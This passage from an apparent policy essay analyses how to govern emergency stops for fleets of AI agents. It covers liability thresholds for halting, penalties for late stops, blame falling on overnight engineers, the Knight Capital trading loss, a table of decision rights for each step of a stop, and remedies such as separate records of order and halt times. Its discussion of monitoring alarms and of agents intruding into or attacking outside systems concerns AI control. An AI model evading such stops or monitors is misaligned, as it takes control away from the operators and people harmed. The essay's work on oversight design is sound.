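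The effect of one-sided liability can be calculated from the earlier example, in which a stop cost the operator 5 million dollars and prevented a loss of 500 million, of which the operator bore 50 million. Suppose the stop also costs customers 15 million. For everyone combined, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20 ÷ 500, or 4 percent. The operator's own threshold depends on what it has to pay afterwards.

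| The operator has to compensate | Calculation | It stops when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50p > 5 | 10% |
| Victims, if it did not stop | 500p > 5 | 1% |
| Customers, if it stopped for a false alarm | 50p > 5 + 15(1 − p) | 31% |
| Both | 500p > 5 + 15(1 − p) | 3.9% |

Liability to both victims and customers brings the operator close to the right threshold for stopping. If it has to compensate only victims, it halts too readily and its customers bear the losses from the interruptions. If it has to compensate only customers, it waits until the danger is far too likely. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies for disobeying an order to stop but would not compensate customers for a mistaken order. Adam Thierer warns in Reason that the bill could change how companies calculate risk, and his worry is justified in this example.

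A late stop needs its own rule. If a company owes the same fixed sum whether it stops its agents after one hour or ten, it has no financial reason to hurry once the deadline has passed. It would be better to charge the company for the damage done after the deadline. For example, a company might have 30 minutes to stop agents that cause $2 million of damage an hour. If the last agent halts after six hours, the company would owe 5.5 × $2 million, or $11 million, and each further hour would add $2 million.

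Liability for wrong stops should exempt honest mistakes by staff, or staff will be reluctant to press the button. London's transport byelaws make this exemption by punishing only people who activate an alarm "without reasonable cause". The distinction between mistakes and misuse matters in practice, because one English train company recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018. Such a rule can be enforced only if someone can identify who raised the alarm, which is difficult where any passer-by can press a button but easy where staff sign their orders.

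Governments can also order a stop wrongly, and a right to challenge the order does little good if officials can replace it faster than a court can review it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court suspended the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court later ruled was not contempt. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

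### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on a misleading display.

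The same could happen to an engineer watching a fleet of agents. At 30 false alarms an hour, one engineer has two minutes for each. If the engineer dismisses a real alarm at four in the morning, the log will contain the engineer's name, but not the names of the manager who chose the threshold or the executive who decided that one person was enough for the night shift.

According to Perez, people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and they tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong. Perez also cites legal scholars who found that designers have an incentive to keep a human in the loop even if that person has no effective way to intervene. Ben Green, who studied 41 oversight policies, similarly concluded that the policies make algorithms look legitimate by promising a human check that people can't perform.

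The person closest to a failure can be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Blaming only the driver left out Uber's decision. A fair inquiry would ask whether a person had the information, time and means to act, and who had decided how much of each to give them.

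### Knight Capital and the broker's own controls

Share trading has a clearer rule about who must control an automated system. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Staff had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the rollout reactivated an old function that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

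The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, investigated and found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a 2 million dollar limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the losses worse.

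The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like errors. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", even if a customer's program generates the orders. However, the broker may assign some checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

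Neither the rule nor Knight's strong financial incentive to avoid the loss prevented it. But the rule clearly made Knight responsible for having a working limit, so the firm could not blame the exchange, a customer or the engineer who missed the eighth server.

A similar rule for agents would make the firm that controls access to a service responsible for a stop that its customers can't override. A bank could be responsible for limiting agents' payments, for example, and a model provider for cutting off inference. US share orders must pass through a broker to reach an exchange, but agents can reach the outside world by many routes. The rule would therefore work best for payments and worst for agents that only need an internet connection.

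### Decision rights for the seven steps

A company can close several of the gaps in advance by writing down who has which role at each step. The table shows a suggested allocation of these roles for a large fleet that serves customers.

| Step | Decides | Executes | May object | Gets notice | Answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Head of risk, who sets the thresholds | Monitoring team | Outside auditor | Duty engineer | Head of risk |
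| Assess | Duty engineer | Security staff and the agents' developers | Anyone who saw the behaviour | Executive on call, and outsiders in danger | Head of security |
| Decide | Duty engineer for one group, executive for the fleet | The same person, by signed order | Managers of affected services, without delaying an urgent stop | Every firm that must act | Executive |
| Transmit | Duty engineer | Staff who run the command channel | Recipient, if the order may be forged | Sender, by a confirmation | Owner of the channel |
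| Carry out | Intervention owner, on the method | Its engineers | Anyone who knows that the method endangers people | Customers | Intervention owner |
| Verify | A reviewer outside the team that ran the agents | Staff with access to logs and outside records | Operator | Executive, and outsiders affected | Reviewer |
| Restart | An independent approver | Operator, in stages | Person who ordered the stop | Customers and affected outsiders | Approver |

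The last column names one party for each step, because people who share responsibility can each assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. It never names the duty engineer, even where the engineer decides. If an executive does not answer the phone and the engineer halts the fleet, the executive should explain the result, because the executive is responsible for the arrangement that left the choice to the engineer. An engineer who deliberately ignores an alarm would still face ordinary discipline.

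The notice column includes outsiders as early as the second step. Under this allocation, OpenAI would have warned Services Australia in August, when it recorded the intrusion. But the table cannot bind other firms, so a contract or a law has to commit a cloud company to its role.

### What the proposed remedies would change

Perez proposes a duty to keep a working stop at each site. This would help most in incidents involving agents or physical harm, where the technology is usually missing. It would do little about the 340 incidents in which somebody had a stop and did not use it. Each site also needs a named party responsible for the duty, or the developer, the customer and the cloud company may each assume that it belongs to another.

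A public emergency power over infrastructure would help when the firms refuse to act or cannot agree. It is also the remedy most likely to hurt bystanders, since an order to a cloud company can interrupt service for thousands of unrelated customers. US environmental law offers a useful limit, letting the regulator issue its own order against an imminent danger if going to court is impracticable, but for no more than 60 days. For a fleet of agents, a first order of a few days would be long enough to find the cause and bring the case before a judge.

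Regulators and independent evaluators also need enforceable access to evidence. Perez points out that the firm that would have to stop now largely decides whether a dangerous threshold has been crossed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. That is a good start, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the evidence embarrasses it. A legal right of access would have to protect customers' data.

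A simpler remedy is to keep separate records of when someone gave the order and when the agents actually halted. Three Mile Island's control room had the equivalent of a record of the order but not of the halt. The halt time should come from a party that received the agents' actions, such as a bank. Suppose the alarm sounds at 23:20, the operator orders a stop at midnight, and the bank records the agents' last payment instruction at 00:47. The operator took 40 minutes to decide, and the firms carrying out the order took another 47. If the only record were the operator's entry "stopped at 00:00", nobody could tell that the second delay had happened or hold the right firm responsible for it.

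Drills would test all of these arrangements before an emergency. If Knight had rehearsed a halt, its staff might have cut off the faulty system instead of experimenting on it while it traded. The drill results should include both recorded times, and someone other than the operator should check the results.

*The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (FOSS Force, 2026) describes a post by Greg Farough of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control of software. Farough objects to leaving a kill switch to the companies that supply the models, and even to relying on an independent organisation to verify it. FOSS Force takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to activate the switch. That is reasonable for a program on one's own computer, but when a fleet of agents is attacking someone else's systems, it would leave the decision to the user, who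 has the least reason to stop them.
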